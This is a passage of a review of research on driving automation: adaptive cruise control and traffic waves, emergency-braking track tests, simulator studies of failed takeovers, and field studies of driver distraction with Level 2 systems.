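When the researchers simulated the same test with the fitted model, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so the model understates how unstable this car is. In simulations of the other cars, one car's ACC would switch off in any line of more than four cars, while a hybrid's kept working in lines of up to 15. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) found that another commercial system was also string unstable. But Gunter and colleagues did not test human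 drivers in the same manoeuvre, and they caution that ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do.

### Do human drivers damp disturbances?

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that human drivers keep traffic more stable than ACC does because their driving varies. The main evidence comes from a test with a line of 25 cars on a 3.2-kilometre stretch of road in Hefei, China. The first driver held a steady speed, and the rest followed as they normally would, without overtaking. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the first car averaged about 39 km/h (24 mph). Speeds fluctuated along the line, but the fluctuations stayed scattered and no stop-and-go wave formed.

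The researchers then simulated the run with ACC. They kept the recorded motion of the first car and replaced the 24 followers with copies of the ACC model, using parameters from Gunter and colleagues' measurements. Small variations in the first car's speed now grew into six distinct bands of slow traffic, which worsened as they moved back along the line.

To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues compared how much space human drivers and ACC systems leave to the car ahead. The ACC data came from OpenACC, an open collection of recordings from 22 cars with commercial ACC. At each speed, they took the 5th and 95th percentiles of spacing as the lower and upper limits of normal following. For ACC, both limits rose in a nearly straight line with speed, as expected if the system keeps a constant time gap. For human drivers, the lower limit also rose in a straight line, but the upper limit rose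 gently at low speeds and steeply above a certain speed.

A second experiment tested whether individual drivers show this bend. On a closed track, a lead car repeated the same series of speed changes while 11 drivers took turns following it, for 109 runs in total. Every driver showed the bend, at speeds between about 14 and 34 km/h, and it also appeared in recordings from two Californian freeways.

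The drivers' time gaps fitted an ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds an exponential tail of occasional long gaps to a bell curve. The 95th-percentile gap was shortest at about 24 km/h and lengthened above that speed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this extra room damps disturbances. When the car ahead slows a little, a driver with a long gap can let it shrink instead of braking, so the next driver meets a smaller drop in speed.

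They also estimated fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in four scenarios, from a calm run to repeated stop-and-go traffic. The simulated ACC line used 2.7 to 5.0 times as much fuel as the human line and emitted proportionally more carbon dioxide. In the calm scenario, both lines averaged about 28 km/h, but the ACC line used 28.5 litres per 100 km and the human line used 6.1.

The direction of the ACC result is credible, because Gunter and colleagues saw real cars amplify a dip in speed, but the size of the effect is not credible. The simulation limits the acceleration that the ACC can command to 3 m/s² in either direction, yet the root-mean-square acceleration in the results ranges from 3.2 to 8.5 m/s². Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking in the waves. The highest value, which is an average over a whole run, is close to the deceleration of an emergency stop. In the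 calm scenario, the standard deviation of speed is 31 km/h around a mean of 28 km/h, which is possible only if some cars reached at least 63 km/h. Real ACC cars do not drive like this, and Zhou and colleagues themselves say that the fuel figures come from one calibrated model and do not apply to every ACC system.

The comparison also has a problem on the human side, because the calm run shows that 25 people can sometimes drive without producing a wave, but not that people generally damp one. In *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014), the first published analysis of the same Hefei experiment, Jiang, Hu and colleagues found that disturbances grew. Although the first car kept a nearly constant speed, the spread of speeds increased from car to car, and the speeds of cars near the back varied by more than 20 km/h. When the first car drove at about 15 km/h, some of those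 at the back occasionally stopped. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018), which covers experiments in China and the United States, reports that the spread of speeds also grew along lines of human drivers, whether they were told to catch up or to drive normally. One of Zhou and colleagues' own human scenarios also had strong waves, in which cars spent 15% of the time below 5 km/h.

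Lines of human drivers seem to differ from ACC lines in how the disturbance grows. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the spread of speeds rose steadily along the line when the first car was slow, and rose quickly and then levelled off when it was faster. In standard models with a fixed preferred gap for each speed, the spread instead grew slowly at first and then ever faster. Simulations reproduced the human pattern when each driver's preferred time gap jumped at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, on average about every seven seconds.

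Simple arithmetic shows why the shape matters. If every driver passes on the previous car's speed fluctuations unchanged and adds independent ones of the same size, the spread of speeds grows with the square root of the position in the line, so the 25th car varies five times as much as the first. If every car instead amplifies a dip in speed by 23%, the factor after 24 followers is about 130, and the cars at the back would stop long before the dip grew that much. Human variability therefore probably creates many of the disturbances, while a badly tuned ACC creates few but amplifies those that reach it. Which line is calmer would then depend on its length and on what happens at the front. Settling this would take a human line and a real ACC line in the same test.

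### A few cars driven differently

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one well-controlled car can make the human drivers around it drive more smoothly. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around and told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Stop-and-go waves formed within about three minutes in every experiment, with no junction or lane change to cause them. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

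That car aimed for the average speed of the traffic and let the gap ahead grow and shrink, slowing only when the gap became too short. In the first experiment, a computer followed this rule, using a target speed the researchers supplied. In the second, a trained human driver followed it. In the third, the computer estimated the average speed from the car's own recent motion.

| Control of the one car | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Cars per hour |
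|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, speed supplied | 3.31 → 0.64 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained human, speed supplied | 2.36 → 1.19 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Computer, speed estimated | 3.85 → 1.74 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The figures compare the traffic just after a wave appeared with the best period under control, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Each kind of experiment was also run only once. But the waves came back when the first two experiments returned to ordinary driving, which is good evidence that the control had suppressed them. The control also needed the right set speed. When the researchers raised the computer's set speed from 7.5 to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could go, a wave returned.

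A ring with one lane leaves out lane changes, lorries and exits. In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 cars that made up at least 2% of the traffic around them. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central computer sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network, and software in the car overrode the factory ACC. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the cars controlled only their speed and did not communicate with one another. The central computer's traffic data gave average speeds for stretches of 500 to 800 metres, about three minutes late.

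*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of one of these cars during a single morning rush hour, using roadside cameras to compare the traffic ahead of the car with the traffic behind it. Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than ahead of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back.

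Halving the variance cuts the standard deviation by about 29%, compared with 50% to 81% in the ring experiments. The motorway comparison is also weaker evidence, because the traffic ahead and behind might have differed anyway. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (2023) reports a larger figure, energy savings of more than 15% with 4% of cars under control, but it comes from simulations.

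Several times during the trial, the front sensor lost track of the car ahead. Hayat and colleagues warn that their controller could then greatly overestimate the gap and drive much too fast, so it needed extra rules for such moments. Their safety rule caps the car's speed so that it can stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible, but this depends on the sensor detecting that car.

### The control law decides

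These results differ mainly because of the control law, the rule that turns sensor readings into acceleration and braking. A car with commercial ACC adjusts its speed to restore a fixed time gap to the car directly ahead, so when that car slows, it soon slows too. The smoothing controllers hold a steady speed and let the gap grow and shrink. Hayat and colleagues used a Toyota RAV4 with its standard ACC sensors, so automakers could probably damp traffic waves with hardware already in their cars.

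In Stern and colleagues' second experiment, a person following the smoothing rule also damped the wave, cutting the spread of speeds by 50%, while a computer following the same rule cut it by 81%. With only one run each, this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect from the argument for uniform reactions if the rule is a good one.

Zhou and colleagues draw a similar design lesson. They criticize only today's rule-based ACC and recommend spacing that adapts to speed and conditions. A machine can adapt its spacing without behaving randomly. If their explanation is right, human driving benefits from the spare room, and its unpredictability is incidental.

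On a road with several lanes, however, other drivers move into a large gap, and drivers who dislike this may choose the shortest setting. In Gunter and colleagues' simulations, the shortest setting amplified the dip in speed faster than the longest for almost every car.

### From waves to crashes

None of these experiments involved crashes or measured crash risk. Stop-and-go waves are expected to raise that risk through braking. A late reaction causes a collision only if the car ahead slows sharply, and each wave exposes every driver in the lane to such a slowdown. Drivers at the back of an unstable line face the sharpest slowdown and may not be able to see its cause.

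The first step of this link has experimental support, since hard braking fell by 74% to 99% when Stern and colleagues switched the control on. The second step, from less braking to fewer crashes, is an inference. The cars were moving at about 17 mph, and Stern and colleagues defined hard braking as a deceleration that stood out from the ordinary variation within the waves. Such braking is far milder than an emergency stop. Hayat and colleagues list reduced safety among the drawbacks of waves, but the source they cite is one of the papers on the ring-road experiments.

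Crash records from freeways can test the second step, but an association between uneven speeds and rear-end crashes could have several explanations. A crash causes a wave, so researchers have to measure the traffic in the minutes before it. Rain, merges and poor visibility can cause both uneven speeds and crashes. The effect of density is harder to separate from the effect of waves, because crowded traffic has both shorter gaps and more waves.

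Comparing traffic in the minutes before each crash with traffic on the same stretch of road at the same hour on crash-free days removes the effects of road layout and, mostly, of commuting patterns. Also matching for traffic density and weather would bring the comparison closer to showing cause. Even then, a few aggressive or distracted drivers could have caused both the uneven speeds and the crash.

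Switching smoothing cars on and off on randomly chosen days would avoid most of these problems. Because crashes are rare, such a trial would first have to count near-crashes and hard braking on the motorway. It would also have to record how severe the crashes were, because smoothing might raise speeds. On the ring, the first computer controller increased traffic flow by 14% by raising the average speed, and on a real road faster traffic could mean fewer but worse collisions.

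## Tests on tracks and in driving simulators

Researchers seldom observe emergencies in ordinary traffic, but they can stage and repeat them on a closed track or in a driving simulator. Some experiments test the automation by driving a car at an obstacle to see whether it brakes. Others test the human supervisor by making the automation fail and recording how the person responds.

### Braking for a stationary vehicle

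In the main IIHS test of AEB, a car approaches a stationary target at 31, 37 and 43 mph. The target is a dummy car or motorcycle, either in the middle of the lane or off to one side. According to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), the car earns points for slowing substantially and for sounding a warning at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact. Braking counts for two thirds of the score. The test also uses a semitrailer, but only to check the warning, and the test driver steers around it.

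At 43 mph, a car covers about 130 feet in 2.1 seconds. Under the braking assumptions that the NTSB used for the Mach-E, it needs about 75 feet to stop, so the driver has 0.9 seconds to start braking fully. An attentive driver facing an obvious threat can usually respond that quickly, but if a driver takes 1.5 seconds, AEB has to prevent the crash.

Carmakers have improved quickly on this test. When IIHS introduced it in 2024, three of the first ten small SUVs earned one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable". By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did. The share was more than 70% among the 85 model-year-2025 vehicles IIHS evaluated and more than 77% among the 2026 models so far (IIHS, 2026). Cars with a good rating stopped short of the dummy car in every run. In American Automobile Association (AAA) tests at speeds up to 35 mph, 2024 models avoided every collision, while models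 from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51% (*Safety Progress in New AEB Technology*, 2024).

Motorcycles remain difficult to avoid. In the February 2025 batch, every car rated acceptable hit the motorcycle in the 43 mph test, some of them while still going faster than 25 mph. Every car rated poor hit it even in the 31 mph test.

The bigger limitation is the top speed of 43 mph. At 70 mph, AEB has to reliably detect the obstacle from about two and a half times as far away, and Ford, as the first section noted, doesn't expect current systems to manage that in the dark. Ford's Mustang Mach-E still won a 2026 IIHS award, because the lower of the two awards depends on the pedestrian test and not on the vehicle-to-vehicle one. A buyer could easily mistake that award for evidence of how the car's AEB performs at motorway speeds.

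IIHS uses only stationary targets, the hardest kind for radar. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for buyers, also tests cars against slower and braking vehicles, as does the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in its own rating programme. A slowing car is easier to detect than a stationary one, so passing that test is weak evidence that a car would brake for a broken-down vehicle. NHTSA tells buyers only whether a car passes, not how well it does, and its original test with a stopped car ran at only 25 mph. In 2024 the agency decided to add pedestrian tests.

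### Pedestrians in the dark

About 77% of the pedestrians who died on US roads in 2023 died at night, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). In 2019, AAA drove four cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark, and the cars hit it in every run. When AAA repeated the test with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same models, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs. The Toyota Camry avoided it every time, according to Carscoops. If each car made the same number of runs, the other three together avoided it in slightly fewer than half of theirs.

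IIHS saw a similar gap when it introduced night ratings in 2022. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 12 vehicles earned the lowest rating or no credit in the dark, and eight of those had earned one of the top two ratings in daylight. In the current test, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, all runs with the adult dummy take place in the dark. The car approaches at 12 and 25 mph when the dummy is crossing the road, and at 25 and 37 mph when it is standing near the edge of the lane. Both scenarios are tested with low beams and with high beams.

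Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) objects that the AAA test speed of 25 mph is too low. More than 80% of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 happened on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. This is a strong objection. A car needs about 28 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 51 feet from 35 mph, so AEB would have to recognise a dark figure from almost twice as far away. Slowing down before impact still helps, though, and the 60% figure counts only complete avoidance.

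Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs. The cars approached a crossing mannequin at 25 mph under three levels of street lighting. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of 53 trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% of 55 and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59.

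Clothing that helps drivers notice pedestrians made some cars less likely to detect the mannequin. Reflective strips at the wrists, knees and ankles help drivers recognise a walking person by the pattern of movement. The CR-V and the CX-5 never slowed for the mannequin with the strips, although both slowed for it in plain black under some lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break the figure into pieces that the software doesn't recognise as a person. AAA dressed its dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear and found no harm in daylight. At night the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

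The CR-V also did not slow for the reflective jacket in any run.

### Tuning to the test, and braking for nothing

IIHS dropped its earlier vehicle test, which ran at 12 and 25 mph, at the end of 2022 because every car was earning the top rating. The CX-5 was rated poor in the vehicle-to-vehicle test as a 2025 model, but IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* gives the redesigned 2026 model a good rating in both that test and the pedestrian test. Some of this progress surely carries over to real roads, but it is hard to know how much. Testers around the world use mannequins that meet the same specification, and Kidd and Spivey worry that this encourages software that is good at recognising mannequins.

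Euro NCAP changed its tests in 2026 partly for this reason. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes wider ranges of speed and position, as well as "robustness layers", which are deliberate departures from the standard scenario. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) covers changes in speed and starting position, roadside clutter, objects that block the view, and glare. In one variation the pedestrian crosses at 8 km/h, a jogging pace. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), laboratories check the performance that the carmaker has predicted. This allows the assessment to cover far more conditions than any laboratory could run, but it relies on the carmaker's predictions for the conditions that laboratories don't check.

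These tests don't measure false braking well. A car that braked for every radar echo would get full marks for stopping in the IIHS test. NHTSA's original AEB procedure did check that the car didn't brake for a steel plate, a strong radar reflector, lying on the road. But false braking in real traffic comes from situations that test designers didn't anticipate, and it is rare per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes hard without cause less than once in 10,000 miles, testers would have to drive about 30,000 miles without a single case, which no track programme does.

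The danger is to the driver behind, who faces the kind of unexpected stop described in the two-car model. The supervising driver could in principle cancel the braking, so the danger also depends on what supervisors can do in practice.

### How researchers stage a failure

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, reproduced failures of real cars to get figures that courts could use. They put 32 people in a simulator, a shortened VW Golf on a moving platform, with a Level 2 system switched on. In one scenario the car braked for no reason. To override this, the driver has to press the accelerator, the opposite of what people do in almost any other emergency. Twenty-five of the 32 failed to override the braking, although 16 participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

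The other scenario was a bend. UN rules limit the sideways acceleration that a Level 2 system may apply to 3 m/s², so at 100 km/h the tightest bend the car can follow has a radius of about 257 metres. In tighter bends the car runs wide, towards oncoming traffic. Paula and colleagues had earlier tested this with a VW and a Tesla and found that the warning to take over came only after the car had crossed the centre line. In the simulator, participants took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, and none of the 32 controlled the situation safely. Part of the delay was the time needed to move their hands back to the wheel, which took about 0.3 seconds in an earlier experiment.

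A result of 32 out of 32 depends as much on the failure as on the drivers, because even a quick response is late if the warning comes after the car has left its lane.

BMW researchers got the opposite result. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested 20 drivers on public motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat could secretly make the car drift towards the hard shoulder. An urgent warning came with the first drift but not the second. In the 18 drives for which video survived, drivers responded in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, faster with the warning, and all of them steered back.

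This test is valuable evidence because it took place on a real road. But the carmaker was testing a feature it wants to sell, and the conditions made the drifts easier to handle. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear, and the silent drift always came second, after participants had learned that the car could drift. Some drivers steered so hard that the safety driver helped to steady the car, so "controllable by all drivers" slightly overstates the result.

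### How long takeovers take

At Level 3 the car prompts the driver to take over when needed, so experiments usually measure takeover time, from the prompt to the driver's first steering or braking input. Zhang and colleagues combined many such experiments in a 2019 meta-analysis. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) gives their mean takeover time as 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

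Holding a phone or similar device added 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time, and a request by sound or vibration cut it by 1.41 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They also took longer when they had more warning, by 0.27 seconds for each extra second according to another analysis. Similarly, in manual driving, drivers brake later when they have a bigger gap.

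A lognormal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a log standard deviation of 0.5, larger than the 0.4 of the "wide-spread" driver in the model. The comparison is rough because the meta-analysis mixes differences between experiments with differences between drivers.

Papadimitriou and colleagues object to the way researchers use takeover time. Experimenters typically call a takeover safe if the driver's first input comes before the system reaches its limit, but the driver then still has to stop the car. If a car at 70 mph requests a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, the driver must brake within about 5.2 seconds to stop in time. A driver who brakes after 5.5 seconds meets the usual criterion but hits the vehicle at about 30 mph. On the lognormal curve above, about 6% of takeovers take longer than 5.2 seconds, whereas under 2% take longer than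 seven.

The quality of the driving afterwards varies too. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the first few seconds after a handover with 41 drivers in a vehicle-in-the-loop setup, which links a vehicle to simulated traffic. They built a model driver with three weaknesses (noisy judgement of distance, a strong aversion to fast-approaching objects, and a delay before each action) and re-estimated these from each person's steering and pedal inputs during the takeover. This model flagged dangerous takeovers earlier than models with fixed settings, which suggests that drivers do not recover in a steady and predictable way. They also cite earlier work in which reaction time and eyes on the road, the two things that carmakers can most easily check, only weakly predicted the quality of control.

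### Supervising widens the spread

At Level 2, the driver may get no takeover request. The clearest comparison of reaction spreads comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues, cited by Paula and colleagues, in which a strong crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Drivers steering by hand responded in 0.69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system took 1.27 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so both the average and the spread were roughly twice as large.

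If reaction times are lognormal, about 0.3% of the manual drivers would take more than two seconds to react. If supervising raised the average reaction time but didn't change the spread in seconds, the share would be about 2%. With the wider spread that Shen and colleagues measured, it is about 11%, so most of the added risk at a two-second limit comes from the wider spread. These estimates are based on two summary figures, and the tail of the real distribution could be thinner or thicker.

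The experiment therefore supports the suspicion raised in the first section that supervisors react more erratically than drivers when a Level 2 system reaches its limits.

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures*, tried to explain the delay. In their scenario, a driver follows 2.5 seconds behind another car at 100 km/h, and the ACC silently stops working just as the front car brakes. They compared this with plain cruise control, which never responds to the car ahead, so the driver expects to do the braking.

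Their model is an evidence accumulation model of the kind described in the section on models. Evidence A grows according to

dA/dt = kε − m + noise

and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. Here ε is the looming prediction error, meaning the difference between how fast the car ahead is growing in the driver's view and how fast the driver expected it to grow. The number k sets how strongly the driver responds to that difference, and m stands for all other evidence for or against braking. With data from five earlier simulator studies of manual driving, the best fit was k = 2.7 and m = 0.

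According to the equation, if there is no noise and the driver expects no looming, the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk to e^(−1/k) of its original length, which is 69% for k = 2.7. If the front car brakes at 3.5 m/s², the gap shrinks that far in 3.5 seconds, and the driver then needs to brake at about 4.7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues considered two reasons why ACC might delay the driver's braking. One is that monitoring is dull and lowers the driver's arousal, which they represented by cutting k to 1.1. The driver then waits until the gap has shrunk to 40%, about 4.9 seconds after the front car starts to brake, and has to brake at about 8.7 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. The other is that the driver expects the ACC to brake, so growth in the apparent size of the car ahead counts as evidence of a need to brake only when it exceeds what a working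 ACC would have allowed.

In the simulator, drivers with ACC braked later than drivers with cruise control, and both groups braked sooner when the front car braked harder. Drivers reacted more quickly than the models had predicted, so the researchers refitted the models, after which both fitted well. The expectation model is somewhat better supported because it reproduced the average ACC delays with the same settings as for cruise control, while the arousal model needed a new value of k. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), which used silent and announced failures in a simulated line of automated vehicles, also found that models based on looming fitted drivers' behavior better than a fixed reaction time.

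In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a test track supervised highly reliable automation for half an hour while following another car. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Although the drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Some may have seen little reason to swerve for a rubbish bag, so the figure probably overstates how many would hit a car. Inattention still doesn't easily explain the crashes. A camera that monitors the driver might catch drowsiness, but it can't detect a driver who is wide awake, looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to deal with it.

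| Experiment | Staged failure | Drivers who did not cope |
|---|---|---|
| Paula and colleagues, simulator | Car runs wide in a tight bend | 32 of 32 |
| Paula and colleagues, simulator | Car brakes for nothing | 25 of 32 |
| Victor and colleagues, test track | Car ignores a stationary object | 21 of 76 |
| Witt and colleagues, motorway | Silent drift, attentive driver, clear shoulder | 0 of 18 |

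The last column mixes outcomes, since only the Victor figure counts collisions. Even so, these are the best available estimates of f, the chance that a supervisor fails when the machine does, and they run from zero to one. Zero out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. If f is 28%, as in Victor and colleagues' study, the machine in the model loses its advantage over the unassisted driver once it misses about 15% of hazards. The results seem to depend on how obvious the failure is. A supervisor can easily see that a car is sliding sideways, but can't tell whether a car that hasn't braked yet is about to.

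### Attention over time

Psychologists have known since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested how long radar operators could keep watching for rare signals, that people get worse at such tasks over time. This is called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a review of its role in partially automated driving, notes that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and that it is more likely when the task demands little and the signals are rare. Both conditions apply to supervising a good Level 2 system on a motorway.

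In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether drivers become less vigilant over time. Participants spent 40 minutes watching for road hazards in a simulated automated car. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Systems Can Make Driving More Stressful*, participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly and rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

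A 30% fall in detections can mean a much larger rise in misses. A driver who catches 90 of every 100 hazards at the start would catch 63 after such a fall, so misses would rise from 10% to 37%. If every hazard that both the driver and the machine missed led to a crash, the machine's break-even miss rate in the model would drop from about 42% to about 11% over one drive.

Manual drivers tire too, so a falling detection rate during automated driving doesn't by itself count against automation. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton later compared the two in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024) and found that vigilance declined more during automated driving. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator experiment that also recorded brain activity, found no overall effect of time on how quickly participants responded to hazards. Their responses slowed slightly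 under partial automation and stayed about the same in manual driving, which is consistent with the 2024 finding, but the effect was much smaller than the 2018 figure suggests. Supervising seems to wear attention down faster than driving does, but the decline may not always be as large as 30%.

### Do the results carry over to the road?

Some critics doubt that laboratory vigilance has much to do with driving. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared the classic experiments with published studies of driving vigilance and found little overlap in the tasks. They also found major differences between simulator and road studies in the instructions participants received and the conditions they drove in. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used a detection task on real roads but described its accuracy for that purpose as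 unproven.

Participants in a simulator are in no danger, so they may watch less carefully than they would at 70 mph on a real motorway. Paula and colleagues reply that earlier studies found good agreement between simulators and real driving. That is more reassuring about the kind of response people make, such as failing to press the accelerator during false braking, than about exact response times. The Victor experiment is important here because participants still crashed when driving a real car, although on a test track.

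Hazards are also unrealistically frequent in laboratory tests. Greenlee and colleagues' participants knew that hazards would come, and their only job was to look for them. An owner may supervise for months without meeting a failure that matters. People generally monitor less well when signals are rarer, so in this respect the experiments probably overestimate how well owners supervise.

Most participants, though, are new to the system, and owners might learn its limits. Paula and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers who knew the limits and had used such a system braked as quickly as manual drivers. In the BMW test, regular users of Level 2 systems had a better idea of who was responsible for the driving, and only one of them thought the system was, but they responded no faster than the newcomers. Experience can also slow responses, as owners come to trust a system that has never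 failed. The one-second improvement between first and second takeovers doesn't settle whether experience helps, because the second failure comes within minutes in the laboratory but may come years later on the road.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues point out that each participant can be truly surprised only once, because after the first failure people expect another. This limitation is the hardest to remove. An experiment with 32 participants gives only 32 reactions to a surprise, too few to say much about the slowest 1% of drivers, who matter most in the collision models. With one reaction per person, it also can't show whether some people are always poor supervisors or everyone is a poor supervisor some of the time. Training or licensing might help in the first case, but in the second the car has to catch the lapse as it happens.

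## Recordings of drivers using partial automation in ordinary traffic

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and data loggers and let drivers use them for their normal trips. The recordings show how people behave after weeks with partial automation, not just in a single test session.

The cameras typically film the driver's face and hands, the dashboard and the road ahead. A logger copies speed, braking, steering and the state of the automation from the car's internal network. Annotators watch the video and mark where the driver is looking, whether a hand is on the wheel and whether the driver is eating or holding a phone. Researchers can then compare the same person's driving with the automation on and off.

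### Fewer short gaps and less speeding

Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022) recorded ten drivers in the Netherlands for *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?* Each driver had a BMW or a Tesla for about 107 days. They drove manually in the first month and could use adaptive cruise control and lane centring whenever they liked in the next two. Over the whole trial, drivers on motorways kept a time gap below one second in a third of the ten-second intervals in which they were following another vehicle, and broke the speed limit in about a fifth. Both were less common in the months when the automation was available.

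Comparing whole months is a good design because the results aren't skewed if drivers switch the automation on only in easy traffic. But the manual month always came first, and the analysis covers only steady driving, meaning stretches of more than 20 seconds in which the driver stayed in one lane and didn't change the settings. Drivers could also undo the benefit, since they were more likely to speed when they overrode ACC with the accelerator.

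Earlier road studies that Varotto and colleagues review mostly found that ACC reduces the share of short gaps and makes gaps more uniform, although one found a shorter median gap with ACC than without. In a test of a prototype on a fixed route, an observer counted gaps below one second seven times less often with the automation on, but more conflicts with other vehicles and more sudden braking.

### More tasks and longer glances

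IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have measured distraction in month-long field trials. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers lent 29 drivers around Boston a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks each. They analysed about 139 hours of motorway driving and measured how much of the time drivers did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

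| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but they became more distracted as they got used to it. Group C, which drove much more and used the system more, was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

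IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes all three groups as more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B this was true only in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, group A was distracted for about 11% of its time using Pilot Assist and 14% of its time driving manually. For group B, the figures were about 11% and 12%. The second-half figures also come from very little driving. Group B's 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction among ten people.

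The same weakness affects a better-known figure from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, which reports that, after a month, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. That result came from an earlier version of group A's data. In the 2024 version, group A drove hands-free for 6.2% of one hour, or about four minutes, and group B never did so in the second half.

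Other studies support the general pattern, with exceptions. The AAA Foundation, the research arm of AAA, summarised two studies by Virginia Tech. In the first, drivers took longer and more frequent glances at things unrelated to driving when ACC and lane keeping were both on. In the second, drivers were more distracted when driving manually, possibly because they did not trust the automation. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) lists the first study as having 50 drivers in 50 cars for a year, and the second as having 120 drivers who shared ten cars and drove for four weeks each. Like the Volvo groups, these two groups fit the idea that people become less careful as they get used to the automation. In a trial lasting six to eight weeks, Sanbonmatsu and Strayer (2023) found more warnings with prolonged use, but drivers'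 secondary tasks hardly changed, apart from more radio listening.

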